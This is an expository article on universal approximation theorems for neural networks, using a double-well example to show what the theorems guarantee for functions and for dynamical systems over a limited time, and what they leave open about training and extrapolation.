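# Neural networks as universal approximators of dynamical systems, and whether generality explains their reach

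## Dynamical systems, neural networks and two meanings of reach

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which a computer tunes until the function's outputs match a set of examples. In recent years one network design, the transformer, has spread through fields that used to have their own methods. According to Teney, Jiang and colleagues in *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026), most of the best models for vision, language and speech are now transformers with only minor differences. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026), a review of the ways transformers fail, lists further uses in robotics, biomedicine, Earth science, fluid dynamics and nuclear physics.

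Neural networks work on many different things, and it is disputed whether the universal approximation theorems explain why. The theorems establish that a large enough network can imitate any continuous function and, over a limited time, any well-behaved system that changes by a fixed rule. A common argument is that a model that can imitate anything should work on everything. The dispute is partly verbal, because "imitate", "learn" and "reach" each have several meanings, and a network can meet one without meeting the others.

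### Systems that change by a rule

A dynamical system is a set of possible states together with a rule for how the state changes over time. The state is a list of numbers that describes the system at one moment, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. *Position*, a paper on forecasting by Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), lists the weather, the brain, epidemics, ecosystems and the economy among the things that such rules can describe at some level.

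The rule may work in steps, taking today's state to tomorrow's, or continuously, as a differential equation x' = f(x), where x' is the rate at which the state x changes. The function f, called the vector field, gives the direction and speed of change at each state. Following the vector field from a starting state traces out a trajectory. Two different trajectories never cross, because the vector field would have to give two directions at the crossing point.

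A convenient small example is the double well, which Ságodi and Park (2026), in *Universal Approximation Theorems for Dynamical Systems with Infinite-Time Horizon Guarantees*, also use. Its state is a single number x between −2 and 2, and its rule is

x' = x − x³.

At x = 0.5 the rule gives 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.375, so the state rises. At x = 2 it gives −6, so the state falls fast. At −1, 0 and 1 it gives zero, so a system in one of those states stays there.

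The name comes from the picture of a bead sliding through thick syrup over a landscape whose height at x is x⁴/4 − x²/2. The landscape has two valleys, at −1 and +1, and a low hill between them at 0. A bead placed exactly on the hilltop stays there, but any nudge sends it into one of the valleys. Near the hilltop a small displacement grows like eᵗ, where t is time, while near the bottom of either valley it shrinks like e⁻²ᵗ. A bead that starts at 0.01 takes about four units of time to reach 0.5, and about two more to come within 3 percent of +1.

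The states −1 and +1 are attractors, meaning that nearby trajectories approach them and then stay near. The state 0 is also a resting state, but unstable. An attractor's basin of attraction is the set of all starting states that lead to it, which here is everything above 0 for +1 and everything below 0 for −1. A system with two or more attractors is multistable, and its long-run outcome depends on where it starts. Durstewitz and colleagues regard multistability as the normal case in complicated systems such as the brain and the climate, where random disturbances can push the state from one basin into another.

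An attractor can be more than a single point. A system that settles into a regular oscillation has a closed loop as its attractor, and a chaotic system has a much more tangled one. A system is chaotic if its states stay within bounds while tiny differences between starting states grow exponentially. A gap of size d between two starting states grows to roughly d·e^(λt) after time t, where λ, the largest Lyapunov exponent, is positive. The natural unit for how far ahead a forecast can reach is 1/λ, the Lyapunov time. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about seven Lyapunov times, since ln 1000 ≈ 6.9.

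The double well is not chaotic. Beads that start at −0.01 and +0.01 move apart, but each settles in its own valley and the gap stops growing at 2. Chaos in a differential equation needs at least three state variables, as in the Lorenz system of 1963, a simplified model of air convection. Durstewitz and colleagues ran the Lorenz system three times from the same start with 1 percent noise, and the runs soon separated. After that point, forecasting the exact trajectory is useless, but it still makes sense to ask how much time the system spends in each region of its state space. For the weather, that is roughly the difference between forecasting next month's storms and describing the climate.

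### What a neural network computes

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (Petersen and Zech, 2024) defines a neuron as a function that multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the sum. One common activation function is r(z) = max(0, z), which is flat below zero and rises in a straight line above it, so each neuron contributes one bend. A network arranges neurons in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next, and ends with one more weighted sum.

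The double well shows what a few bends can do. Take a network with two neurons,

N₂(x) = 6·r(−x − 1) − 6·r(x − 1).

It agrees with x − x³ exactly at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. As a dynamical system it is badly wrong, because N₂ is zero everywhere between −1 and 1: the hill and both valleys have flattened into one floor, and a bead placed at 0.5 never moves. With eight neurons the fit is much better. For positive x the formula is

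N₈(x) = 0.75x − 1.5·r(x − 0.5) − 3·r(x − 1) − 4.5·r(x − 1.5),

and for negative x it is the mirror image, with the sign reversed. (Two neurons supply the straight part, 0.75x, and three bends on each side supply the rest.)

| State x | True rate x − x³ | Two neurons | Eight neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −1.875 | −3 | −1.875 |
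| 1.75 | −3.609 | −4.5 | −3.938 |
| 2 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The eight-neuron network is never off by more than a third on the interval, and its output is zero only at −1, 0 and 1. It therefore has the right attractors and basins, though its speeds are slightly off.

In practice, people train a network instead of choosing its weights by hand like this. Training starts with random weights and a set of examples, which for the double well might be measured states paired with their rates of change. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the examples. The computer finds a direction in which a small change to all the weights would reduce the loss, takes a small step that way, and repeats. This procedure, gradient descent, is also a dynamical system, whose state is the list of weights. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (Chemnitz, Engel and colleagues,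 2026) therefore distinguishes the dynamics *on* a network, as data pass through fixed weights, from the dynamics *of* the network, as training changes the weights.

### Five designs

In a feedforward network, data pass through the layers once, in one direction. The network has no memory, so the same input always produces the same output. N₂ and N₈ are feedforward networks with a single layer of neurons between input and output.

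A recurrent network computes its state at each step from its previous state and any new input. This makes it a dynamical system, and *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (2021) analyses recurrent networks this way, using fixed points and basins of attraction.

A reservoir computer is a recurrent network with fixed random connections, and training adjusts only its output weights. *Dynamics and Computational Principles of Echo State Networks* (2025) traces the idea to a 2001 report by Herbert Jaeger and a 2002 paper by Wolfgang Maass and colleagues. Once trained, the network can run on its own by taking each output as its next input. *Error Bounds and Periodic-Point Approximation in Autonomous Echo State Networks* (2026) studies networks run this way.

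A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a differential equation whose vector field is a neural network. Replacing x − x³ with N₈(x) in the double well gives a neural ODE with eight neurons. Neural ODEs also arise from very deep networks. If each layer only adds a small correction to the previous layer's output, passing through the layers amounts to following a differential equation in small steps.

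A transformer takes in a list of tokens, which are small pieces of input such as words or parts of words, and converts each into a list of numbers. Its central operation, attention, scores how relevant every token is to every other and then blends their numbers in proportion to the scores. Transformers tend to be large. In *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (Zhai, Grebogi and Lai, 2026), the transformers had about a million trainable weights, while the reservoir computers they were compared with had about a thousand.

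### Three questions that often run together

Claims about what neural networks "can do" tend to mix three questions. These correspond roughly to approximation, optimisation and generalisation, the headings under which Petersen and Zech organise the mathematics of deep learning.

One question is whether any setting of the weights gives the right behaviour. The eight weights and bends above do so for the double well, to a decent tolerance. The universal approximation theorems answer this question for much larger classes of targets. They concern families of networks. A family is a universal approximator if, for every target in a stated class and every tolerance, it contains a network within that tolerance of the target.

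The existence of such a setting does not mean that training will find it from finite data. Petersen and Zech point out that the loss is usually a rugged function of the weights, and that gradient descent has no general guarantee of reaching the lowest point. Ságodi and Park state that their theorems prove that good networks exist but leave open whether training can find them.

A trained network can fit its data and still be wrong beyond it. Suppose that every measurement of the double well comes from a bead that started above 0. The rule x − x³ fits all of them, but so does a rule that is x − x³ above 0 and x − 4x³ below it, which puts the left-hand valley at −0.5 instead of −1. No number of such measurements can distinguish the two rules. Which one a trained network ends up closer to depends on its inductive bias, meaning whatever makes a learner prefer some solutions over others that fit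 the data equally well. Both the network's design and the training procedure contribute to this bias.

Some cases of going "beyond the data" are harder than others. The easiest is a new starting point in a basin that the data already cover. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, argue that one long enough trajectory is enough to determine the behaviour on its attractor, even a chaotic one, but that a different basin has different long-run statistics and so counts as a new domain. Since basins do not overlap, *Learning Beyond Experience* (2025) uses multistable systems as a natural test of whether a model can extend to regions it never saw in training.

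The rule itself can also change. If a constant push c is added to the double well, so that x' = x − x³ + c, both valleys survive while c is small. Once c passes about 0.385, the left valley vanishes and every bead ends up on the right. A model trained only at small values of c has to predict this loss using data in which both attractors are present. Zhai and colleagues set up a harder version with a simulated food chain of three species. The populations fluctuate chaotically when the environment's carrying capacity is below a threshold near 0.99976, and eventually collapse when it is above. They trained their networks at capacities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99 and tested them at 1.0.

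### Two meanings of reach

The word "reach" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean the range of problems that one kind of model can be used for. The transformer's reach is wide in this sense, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives an engineering reason, which is that a transformer can process any input that people can organise into a set or sequence of tokens. Engineers cut an image into small square patches and treat the patches much as they treat words. They did something similar for sound, and *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes this as a shift from designing a structure for each kind of data to recoding the data to suit one structure. In robotics, according to *Foundation Models in Robotics* (2026), the same approach turns planning, perception and control into problems about sequences.

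Reach can also mean how far a trained model stays accurate beyond its data. Either kind of reach can exist without the other. A design might succeed on a thousand problems, with fresh training for each, while every trained model fails as soon as conditions leave the range of its examples. A model built around the equations of one physical system might extrapolate very well and be useless for anything else. Zero-shot use falls somewhere in between, because a single trained model is applied to a new system with no further training and only a short stretch of that system's data as input. Success there is evidence of reach in both senses, but the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the new system resembles those the model was trained on.

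Three views compete to explain how far neural networks reach.

One view is that generality explains the reach of neural networks, because a model that can represent any pattern needs only enough data and computing power to learn whichever pattern is there. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, comes close to this view in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), where he writes of an algorithm that could learn "any distribution of data" (quoted in VentureBeat).

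A rival explanation for the reach of neural networks is that the solutions they tend to find happen to resemble the regularities of real data.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the remaining view in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that complex systems such as human beings and their societies stay out of reach whatever network anyone uses, because mathematics can model them only partially and for limited purposes.

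## What the universal approximation theorems prove about functions

The eight-neuron network for the double well differs from x − x³ by at most 1/3 everywhere between −2 and 2. Adding neurons can make that error arbitrarily small. The universal approximation theorem extends this result to every continuous function, with any number of inputs and outputs.

The version that Funahashi and Nakamura (1992) give in *Neural Networks, Approximation Theory, and Dynamical Systems* runs as follows. Let K be a compact set of inputs, each a list of d numbers, and let f be a continuous function that turns each input in K into a list of m numbers. Let σ be a sigmoid, meaning a continuous activation function that rises between two finite limits, such as σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which climbs from 0 to 1. Then for every tolerance ε > 0 there exist a whole number N, an m × N matrix A, an N × d matrix B and a list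 θ of N numbers such that

max |f(x) − Aσ(Bx + θ)| < ε, where the maximum runs over all x in K.

Like the eight-neuron network, Aσ(Bx + θ) is a feedforward network with one hidden layer, meaning a layer between input and output. B holds the weights on the inputs, θ holds the biases, σ acts separately on each of the N entries of Bx + θ, and A holds the weights of the final sum. The network has N(d + m + 1) adjustable numbers.

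Chong (2020), in *A closer look at the approximation capabilities of neural networks*, defines a compact set as one that is bounded and contains all its limit points. The interval from −2 to 2, including both endpoints, is compact. The whole number line is not, and neither is the interval from 0 to 1 without 0. On the latter, 1/x is continuous but grows without bound near 0, while a sum of N sigmoids stays bounded, so no such network can stay within any fixed tolerance of 1/x over the whole interval.

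The maximum makes the approximation uniform, so the tolerance holds at every point of K and not just on average. This matters for a dynamical system because a network with a tiny average error could still have a rate of zero in a narrow strip around x = 0.3, and a bead that should slide into the right-hand valley would get stuck in that strip.

The words "there exist" come after "for every tolerance", so N may depend on f, K and ε. A tighter tolerance may need a larger network, and there may be no network that equals f exactly. For instance, a finite sum of smooth sigmoids is smooth, so no such sum reproduces the corner of |x| at zero, though these sums can approximate |x| on K within any positive tolerance.

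### Three proofs in one year

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in 1969 that networks without a hidden layer cannot compute some very simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which equals 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. By the late 1980s, networks with hidden layers were doing well on many practical problems. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) asked whether these successes reflected some general capability or were "merely flukes". Three groups published proofs in 1989 that networks with hidden layers do have such a capability.

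Funahashi's *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks* (1989) starts from a formula by Irie and Miyake that represents a function as an integral over infinitely many neurons. A finite sum can then approximate the integral.

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) proved by contradiction that sums of sigmoids can approximate any continuous function on the unit cube as closely as desired. If they could not, two standard results of functional analysis, the Hahn–Banach and Riesz theorems, would give a way to spread positive and negative weight over the cube, not zero everywhere, so that every sigmoid has a weighted total of zero. By making the sigmoids steeper until they became steps in the limit, Cybenko showed that every half-space must then have zero total weight. This implies that the weight is zero everywhere, which is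 a contradiction.

Hornik and colleagues used the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, by which a family of functions can approximate every continuous function on a compact set if it contains the constants, is closed under addition and multiplication, and includes, for any two points, a function that takes different values at them. Networks with one hidden layer are closed under addition but generally not under multiplication. Networks with cosine activations are an exception, because the product of two cosines is a sum of two cosines.

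Cybenko's proof never constructs a network, and none of the three papers offers a practical way to find the weights.

Later theorems identified which activation functions work. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, proved universal approximation for every continuous activation function that is bounded and not constant. He concluded that networks get their generality more from their layered design than from the choice of activation function, though some activation functions may do better than others on particular learning problems. Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, proved that a continuous activation function gives a universal approximator if and only if it is not a polynomial. Their theorem covers r(z) = max(0, z), which Hornik's does not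 because the function is unbounded.

Polynomial activations fail because adding neurons does not raise the degree of their sum. If every neuron squares its input, any sum of neurons is at most quadratic. The best quadratic approximation to x − x³ between −2 and 2 is the straight line −2x, which is off by as much as 2.

Hutter, in *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*, sketches why smooth activations that are not polynomials succeed. If two neurons have the same bias b and slightly different input weights near zero, the difference in their outputs divided by the difference in their weights is close to t·σ′(b), where t is the input and σ′ is the slope of the activation σ. Further differences of the same kind approximate multiples of t², t³ and every higher power. This works because any smooth function that is not a polynomial has some point b where none of its derivatives is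 zero. Weighted sums of these powers are polynomials, which are universal approximators by a classical theorem of Weierstrass.

### Building a curve out of steps

For one input there is a more direct way to see that the theorem is true. The function σ(100(x − 0.2)) is nearly 0 to the left of 0.2 and nearly 1 to the right, with a steep climb between. Subtract the same step moved to 0.4:

σ(100(x − 0.2)) − σ(100(x − 0.4)).

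This function is a bump that equals 0.9999 at x = 0.3, one half at each edge, and 0.00005 at x = 0.1 and x = 0.5. Multiplying it by a constant sets its height. A row of such bumps, each as tall as the target function at its location, adds up to a rough copy of the target.

Take x − x³ between 0 and 1, and cut the interval into five pieces of width 0.2. At the midpoints the function equals 0.099, 0.273, 0.375, 0.357 and 0.171, so these are the five heights. Where one bump ends and the next begins, two sigmoids sit at the same place and merge into one, which leaves

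S(x) = 0.099 + 0.174·σ(100(x − 0.2)) + 0.102·σ(100(x − 0.4)) − 0.018·σ(100(x − 0.6)) − 0.186·σ(100(x − 0.8)).

A fifth neuron with an input weight of zero can supply the constant. At x = 0.5 the network gives 0.375, which is correct to three decimal places. At x = 0.25 it gives 0.272, but the true value is 0.234. The worst error is at x = 1, where the network gives 0.171 and the true value is 0.

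Narrower steps reduce the error. The function never changes faster than 2 units per unit of x on this interval, so with N equal steps and steep enough sigmoids, each step's height is within about 1/N of the true value across its piece. The worst error is 0.093 with ten steps and 0.0099 with a hundred. The same argument works for any continuous function on a compact set, because such a function varies as little as required across every piece once the pieces are small enough.

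The construction is harder with several inputs and a single hidden layer. Each neuron responds to one weighted sum of its inputs, so its output is constant in every direction perpendicular to its weight vector. In the plane, two neurons therefore make a long wall instead of a bump. Hutter shows how a second hidden layer solves this. To pick out a box in d dimensions, use 2d steps, one for each face, each equal to 1 on the inner side of its face. Their sum is 2d inside the box and at most 2d − 1 outside, so one more step that switches on at 2d − ½ equals 1 inside the box and 0 elsewhere. Sums of boxes with suitable heights can then approximate any continuous function. A single hidden layer is also enough, but only by overlapping many walls so that they cancel where needed, which is roughly how the proofs with cosines work.

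### The price of generality

If f changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, a tolerance of ε calls for boxes about ε wide, and a d-dimensional cube holds about (1/ε)ᵈ of them. Smoother functions need fewer neurons. For a general target with s bounded derivatives, the number of neurons grows like ε^(−d/s). Leaving out constant factors, a tolerance of 0.01 gives these sizes:

| Inputs d | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 5 |
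|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 16 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁴⁰ |

Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Cybenko already suspected in 1989 that most approximation problems would need "astronomical numbers of terms".

Hutter also gives a matching lower bound for every method whose weights vary continuously with the target. The bound holds because an arbitrary function can take an unrelated value in each box, so describing it takes about one number per box.

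The condition on the weights rules out some strange exceptions. For example, there is a smooth activation function that reproduces every polynomial with rational coefficients, each on its own stretch of the number line. A single neuron with this activation can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 if its bias selects the right stretch. This is useless in practice, because a slight change in the target can require a very different bias, and gradient descent would have to pass through bad approximations all the way there.

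A network needs 196,608 inputs to process a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels. A network large enough to approximate a general function of that many variables would not fit on any computer, unless the function were extraordinarily smooth. Yet networks classify photographs well, so the functions they approximate must be far easier to approximate than the general case, though the theorem does not explain why.

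### Barron's class of easier functions

Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, identified a class of functions that escapes the curse, at least as far as the rate goes. Fourier analysis writes a function f as a combination of waves, with an amplitude f̂(ω) for each frequency ω, which is itself a list of d numbers. Barron's measure of difficulty is

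C_f = ∫ |ω| |f̂(ω)| dω,

which is large when f contains a lot of rapid oscillation. If C_f is finite, then for every N there is a network of N sigmoids whose average squared error over a ball of radius ρ is at most (2ρC_f)²/N. The number of inputs does not appear in the exponent.

In the proof, Barron writes f as an average over infinitely many sigmoids and draws N of them at random. As in an opinion poll, the expected squared error falls like 1/N however large the population is. At least one sample must do as well as the average, and that sample is the network.

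The bell curve e^(−|x|²/2) has C_f of at most √d. On a ball of radius 1 with ten inputs, the bound on the mean squared error is therefore 40/N, so 400,000 neurons are enough for a root-mean-square error of 0.01. With a hundred inputs, four million are enough.

Barron also proved that this advantage comes from adjusting the weights inside the neurons. If someone fixes N functions in advance, such as a list of powers, and tunes only their coefficients, then for some functions in the class the squared error falls no faster than (1/N)^(2/d). With ten inputs, ignoring constants, a typical error of 0.01 would again take 10²⁰ terms.

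A function with finite C_f has a continuous gradient, so Barron's theorem doesn't cover functions with jumps or sharp corners. Having about d/2 + 2 derivatives guarantees a finite C_f, which means 7 derivatives for ten inputs and 52 for a hundred. Even a finite C_f can be enormous. For functions that depend only on the distance from a centre, it typically grows exponentially with d (the bell curve is an exception), which brings back the curse of dimensionality through the constant in the error bound. The theorem also bounds only the average error, so the network may be far off in small regions.

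However, C_f is moderate for many functions built by adding, multiplying and composing simpler ones. Barron suggested that functions in science and engineering often arise this way, though his theorem does not show this.

### Deep, narrow networks and transformers

The classical theorems let the hidden layer grow as wide as necessary. Later versions fix the width and let the number of layers grow. With the activation r, a width of d + 1 neurons is enough to approximate every continuous function of d inputs with one output on a compact set, while a width of d is too narrow. The case of one input shows why. A layer with a single neuron either never rises or never falls as its input increases, and a chain of such layers has the same limitation. It cannot follow x − x³, which falls, rises and falls again. Two neurons per layer are enough. (For some targets depth also saves neurons.)

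Transformers need their own theorem because their input is a list of tokens, and their feedforward layers apply the same function to each token separately. Without attention, the output at the word "bank" could never depend on whether "river" came before it. In *A unified framework on the universal approximation of transformer-type architectures*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) prove that a transformer is universal if its feedforward layers are non-linear, as almost all are, and its attention layers can make tokens distinguishable. This second condition means that whenever two inputs differ by more than a reordering, every token ends up with a different value in one than in the other. The value of a single token then identifies the whole input, and the feedforward layers only have to map that value to the right output. For the standard kind of attention, one attention layer is enough, given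 sufficiently many feedforward layers.

In a plain transformer, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way, so the model can approximate only functions that share this symmetry. Engineers remove this restriction by adding a fixed list of numbers to each token based on its position.

The transformer theorem is weaker than the classical one. Cheng and colleagues measure error as an average over the compact set rather than at the worst point, and their theorem covers only lists of a fixed length.

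### What the theorem leaves open

Hornik and colleagues concluded from their result that any failure in practice must come from inadequate learning, too few neurons, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. They also wrote that the successes up to then were "not just flukes" but a reflection of universal approximation. This second claim does not follow, because a method can be universal and still be a poor way to learn. The staircase S(x), for example, also belongs to a universal family, but it is little more than a table of stored values.

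The theorem leaves training to find the weights, and that can be hard even for a simple target. Funahashi and Nakamura describe a striking case. Four sigmoids can approximate the product xy to any tolerance, but no four-sigmoid network is the best one. The reason is visible in a formula. For a small number h and a suitable bias b, the combination

σ(b + h(x + y)) + σ(b − h(x + y)) − σ(b + h(x − y)) − σ(b − h(x − y))

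is close to xy multiplied by 4h²σ″(b), where σ″ is the second derivative. Dividing by that factor gives the product, and the approximation improves as h shrinks, but the output weights grow like 1/h². A training procedure that kept improving the fit would send them towards infinity. Barron showed that one can reach his error bound by adding neurons one at a time, which makes the search smaller. Even so, in 1993 he knew of no algorithm that provably finds accurate networks in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs.

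The theorem also assumes that f is given, while in practice people have only examples of it. According to Hutter, one hidden layer of T neurons can fit any T examples exactly, and some tasks need far fewer. He calculates that 1,080 neurons are enough for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures in 21,000 categories, barring unlucky coincidences in the data. Such a network has over 200 million weights, and a perfect score on those pictures would not be evidence that it could label a new one correctly.

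The number of examples needed depends on the target function. Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, bounded the average squared error of a network fitted to M observations by a multiple of C_f·√((d/M)·log M). Using a hundred times as much data reduces this bound to a little over a tenth of its value. The bound is useful only when C_f is moderate, and nobody can determine C_f from the data beforehand.

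Outside K the theorem gives no bound. The staircase S(x) was built for inputs between 0 and 1, and at x = 2 it gives 0.171, where the true value is −6. The eight-neuron network, built for inputs between −2 and 2, continues in a straight line beyond them. At x = 3 it gives −14.25 instead of −24, and at x = 10 it gives −72 instead of −990. The state of a dynamical system moves, so even a trajectory that starts well inside K can leave it.

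## What the theorems prove about dynamical systems over a limited time

A network that approximates the vector field of a dynamical system defines a dynamical system of its own. Even if both systems start at the same state, their trajectories can drift apart, because small differences between the vector fields can accumulate. In a 1992 report, followed by a journal article in 1993, Funahashi and Nakamura proved that a large enough recurrent network still stays as close to the true trajectories as desired, for any length of time fixed in advance.

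Their networks run in continuous time. Unit i has a state uᵢ, which changes according to

uᵢ' = −uᵢ/τ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ σ(uⱼ),

where σ is a smooth sigmoid, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from unit j to unit i, and τ is a time constant that all units share. Without connections, every unit would simply decay towards zero, shrinking by a factor of e in each stretch of time τ. The network has n output units, one for each state variable of the target system, and N hidden units, which correspond to nothing in the target.

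The theorem runs as follows. Let x' = F(x) be a dynamical system on an open set W, with n state variables and a continuously differentiable F. Let K be a compact subset of W and T a finite time. Then for every ε > 0 there exist a number N and a recurrent network with n output units and N hidden units such that, for every trajectory x(t) that starts in K and a suitable starting state of the network,

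max |x(t) − u(t)| < ε, where the maximum runs over all times from 0 to T.

Here u(t) is the list of output-unit states. The same network works for every starting point in K, and only its starting state changes between trajectories. The statement fixes both T and ε before N, so a longer run may need a larger network.

### From a vector field to a recurrent network

The proof has to handle trajectories that leave K. For x' = x with K = [−1, 1], a trajectory can reach about 148 by time 5. However, the states that trajectories starting in K visit between times 0 and T also form a compact set, because a trajectory's position depends continuously on its starting point and on time. Funahashi and Nakamura widen this set by a small margin and approximate F on the widened set. A network trajectory that strays from the true one by less than the margin then stays where the approximation is good.

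The function theorem supplies A, B and θ such that Aσ(Bx + θ) is close to F(x) throughout the widened set. To this they add the weak decay that every unit in their networks has:

x' = −x/τ + Aσ(Bx + θ).

The decay does not improve the fit, but it adds little error if τ is large. Let δ be the largest difference between F and the right-hand side of this equation.

Now let d be the gap between the true trajectory and the approximate one. It can widen because the two vector fields differ by up to δ at the same state. It can also widen because the two trajectories are at different states, where F takes different values. If L is a Lipschitz constant of F, meaning that F never differs between two states by more than L times their distance, this adds at most L·d. The gap therefore grows no faster than d' = Ld + δ, and a gap that starts at zero is at most

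(δ/L)(e^(LT) − 1)

by time T. For a fixed T this is a fixed multiple of δ, so a good enough approximation of F brings it below ε/2.

The equation does not yet have the form of a recurrent network, because σ acts on weighted mixtures of the state variables, whereas in the network it acts on the state of one unit at a time. Funahashi and Nakamura therefore give each mixture its own unit. They define y = Bx + θ, a list of N numbers, and work out how it changes as x moves:

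y' = Bx' = −y/τ + BAσ(y) + θ/τ.

The outputs now follow x' = −x/τ + Aσ(y). Apart from the constant θ/τ, the two equations describe a recurrent network with weights A from the hidden units to the outputs and weights BA among the hidden units. A large enough τ makes this constant as small as necessary. Since a larger τ does not make the rest of the network steeper, the bound on the gap applies again, and dropping the constant widens the gap by at most another ε/2.

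The double well shows why the hidden units are necessary. A single unit with the usual sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) follows the rule u' = −u/τ + wσ(u), so its rate of change at u = 0 is w/2. The double well has a rate of zero there, so w would have to be zero, and then the state could only decay. Hidden units are also needed for the Lorenz system, which contains products of two state variables. A network with one unit per variable can only add up separate functions of each variable, but hidden units apply sigmoids to weighted sums of the variables, and sums of these sigmoids can approximate a product.

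The theorem also requires a suitable starting state, in which the hidden units start at exactly Bx(0) + θ. In the network used in the proof, the hidden units drive the outputs but receive nothing back from them. If the network is following a bead at rest in the right-hand valley and someone pushes its output unit up by 0.1, the hidden units don't change, and the output stays about 0.1 too high for a time comparable to τ. A real bead would slide back within a few units of time. The theorem covers only undisturbed trajectories from correctly prepared starts, so a network can satisfy it and still respond to a disturbance quite differently from the system it approximates.

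Little in this argument is specific to neural networks. Polynomials can also approximate F on a compact set, so the same bound on the gap applies to them. Over a limited time, any family of models that can approximate every vector field can also approximate every trajectory.

### How fast errors can grow

For the double well, the slope of x − x³ is 1 − 3x², which falls from 1 at the hilltop (x = 0) to −11 at x = ±2, so the Lipschitz constant on [−2, 2] is L = 11. The bound guarantees a trajectory error of at most 0.01 at T = 1 only if the vector-field error δ is at most 0.11/(e¹¹ − 1), or about 2 × 10⁻⁶. For T = 2, δ must be at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

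These figures are a worst case, because L measures how steep the vector field is but ignores whether the slope is positive or negative. At x = 2 the slope is −11, so nearby beads rush together and errors shrink very fast. Beads move apart only between about −0.58 and 0.58, where the slope is positive, and never faster than eᵗ. Using this rate in the argument gives the much smaller bound δ(e^T − 1).

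The difference is large enough to change what one would conclude about the size of the network. Take a neural ODE whose vector field is made of straight pieces, like the eight-neuron network N₈, but with many more bends at equal distances. If each piece has width h, the vector-field error is at most 1.5h². To keep the trajectory error within 0.01, the two bounds then call for these numbers:

| Run length T | Largest δ, using L = 11 | Pieces | Largest δ, using a growth rate of 1 | Pieces |
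|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3,600 | 0.0058 | 65 |
| 2 | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 880,000 | 0.0016 | 124 |
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁵ | 1.3 × 10¹³ | 0.000068 | 595 |

N₈ is off by as much as 1/3, but it does far better than the general bound guarantees. For T = 1 that bound allows a trajectory error of about 1,800, in a system whose states all lie between −2 and 2. A bead that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.84 after one unit of time, and N₈ puts it at 0.76. After two units the true position is 0.97 and N₈'s is 0.89, and the gap then closes as both settle at 1.

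Near the hilltop, errors do grow exponentially. The true bead takes about four units of time to get from 0.01 to 0.5, and in that time N₈'s bead reaches only 0.21. An extremely accurate network would also go wrong, only later. If its rate at x = 0 were 10⁻⁶ instead of zero, a bead starting there would drift by 0.01 in about nine units of time and end up in the right-hand valley, while the true bead would never move. In a chaotic system, errors grow exponentially along nearly every trajectory, so the exponential factor there comes mostly from the system and is only partly an artefact of the proof.

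This is why T has to be finite. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Brief Survey on the Approximation Theory for Sequence Modelling* that a good approximation of the vector field is enough over a limited time but generally not over an unlimited one. Theorems about unlimited time need extra conditions such as fading memory, which means that the distant past influences the present less and less.

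### Copying a single curve

Funahashi and Nakamura derived a corollary that makes the generality of their networks look less impressive. For any continuous curve over a limited time, there is a recurrent network whose outputs trace it to within any tolerance, even if no dynamical system in those variables could produce the curve. For example, a figure of eight in the plane crosses itself at an angle, so it can't be a trajectory of any vector field in the plane. Adding time as a third coordinate separates the two passes through the crossing point, so the curve no longer meets itself. One can then easily construct a vector field that has the curve as a trajectory, and the main theorem guarantees a recurrent network that approximates it.

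A network that reproduces one recording may only copy that recording and be useless for any other starting state. The main theorem is stronger because a single network must work for every starting state in K, but the theorem takes F as given.

### Steps, inputs and whole functions

Most recurrent networks used in practice run in discrete steps. Schäfer and Zimmermann proved the corresponding theorem for them in *Recurrent Neural Networks Are Universal Approximators* (2006). *Universal approximation of flows of control systems by recurrent neural networks* (Aguiar, Das and Johansson, 2023) gives a full proof that tracks the error at every step.

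Suppose the true system takes x to f(x), the slope of f is at most L in size, and the network is off by at most δ at each step. A gap d between the two then becomes at most Ld + δ after one more step, so if they start from the same point, the gap after k steps is at most δ(1 + L + … + L^(k−1)). For the chaotic rule that turns x into 4x(1 − x), the slope between 0 and 1 never exceeds 4 in size. After ten steps the factor multiplying δ is 349,525, so the bound guarantees an accuracy of 0.01 only if δ is at most about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Along a typical trajectory the gap roughly doubles at each step, so its growth over ten steps is closer to a thousandfold.

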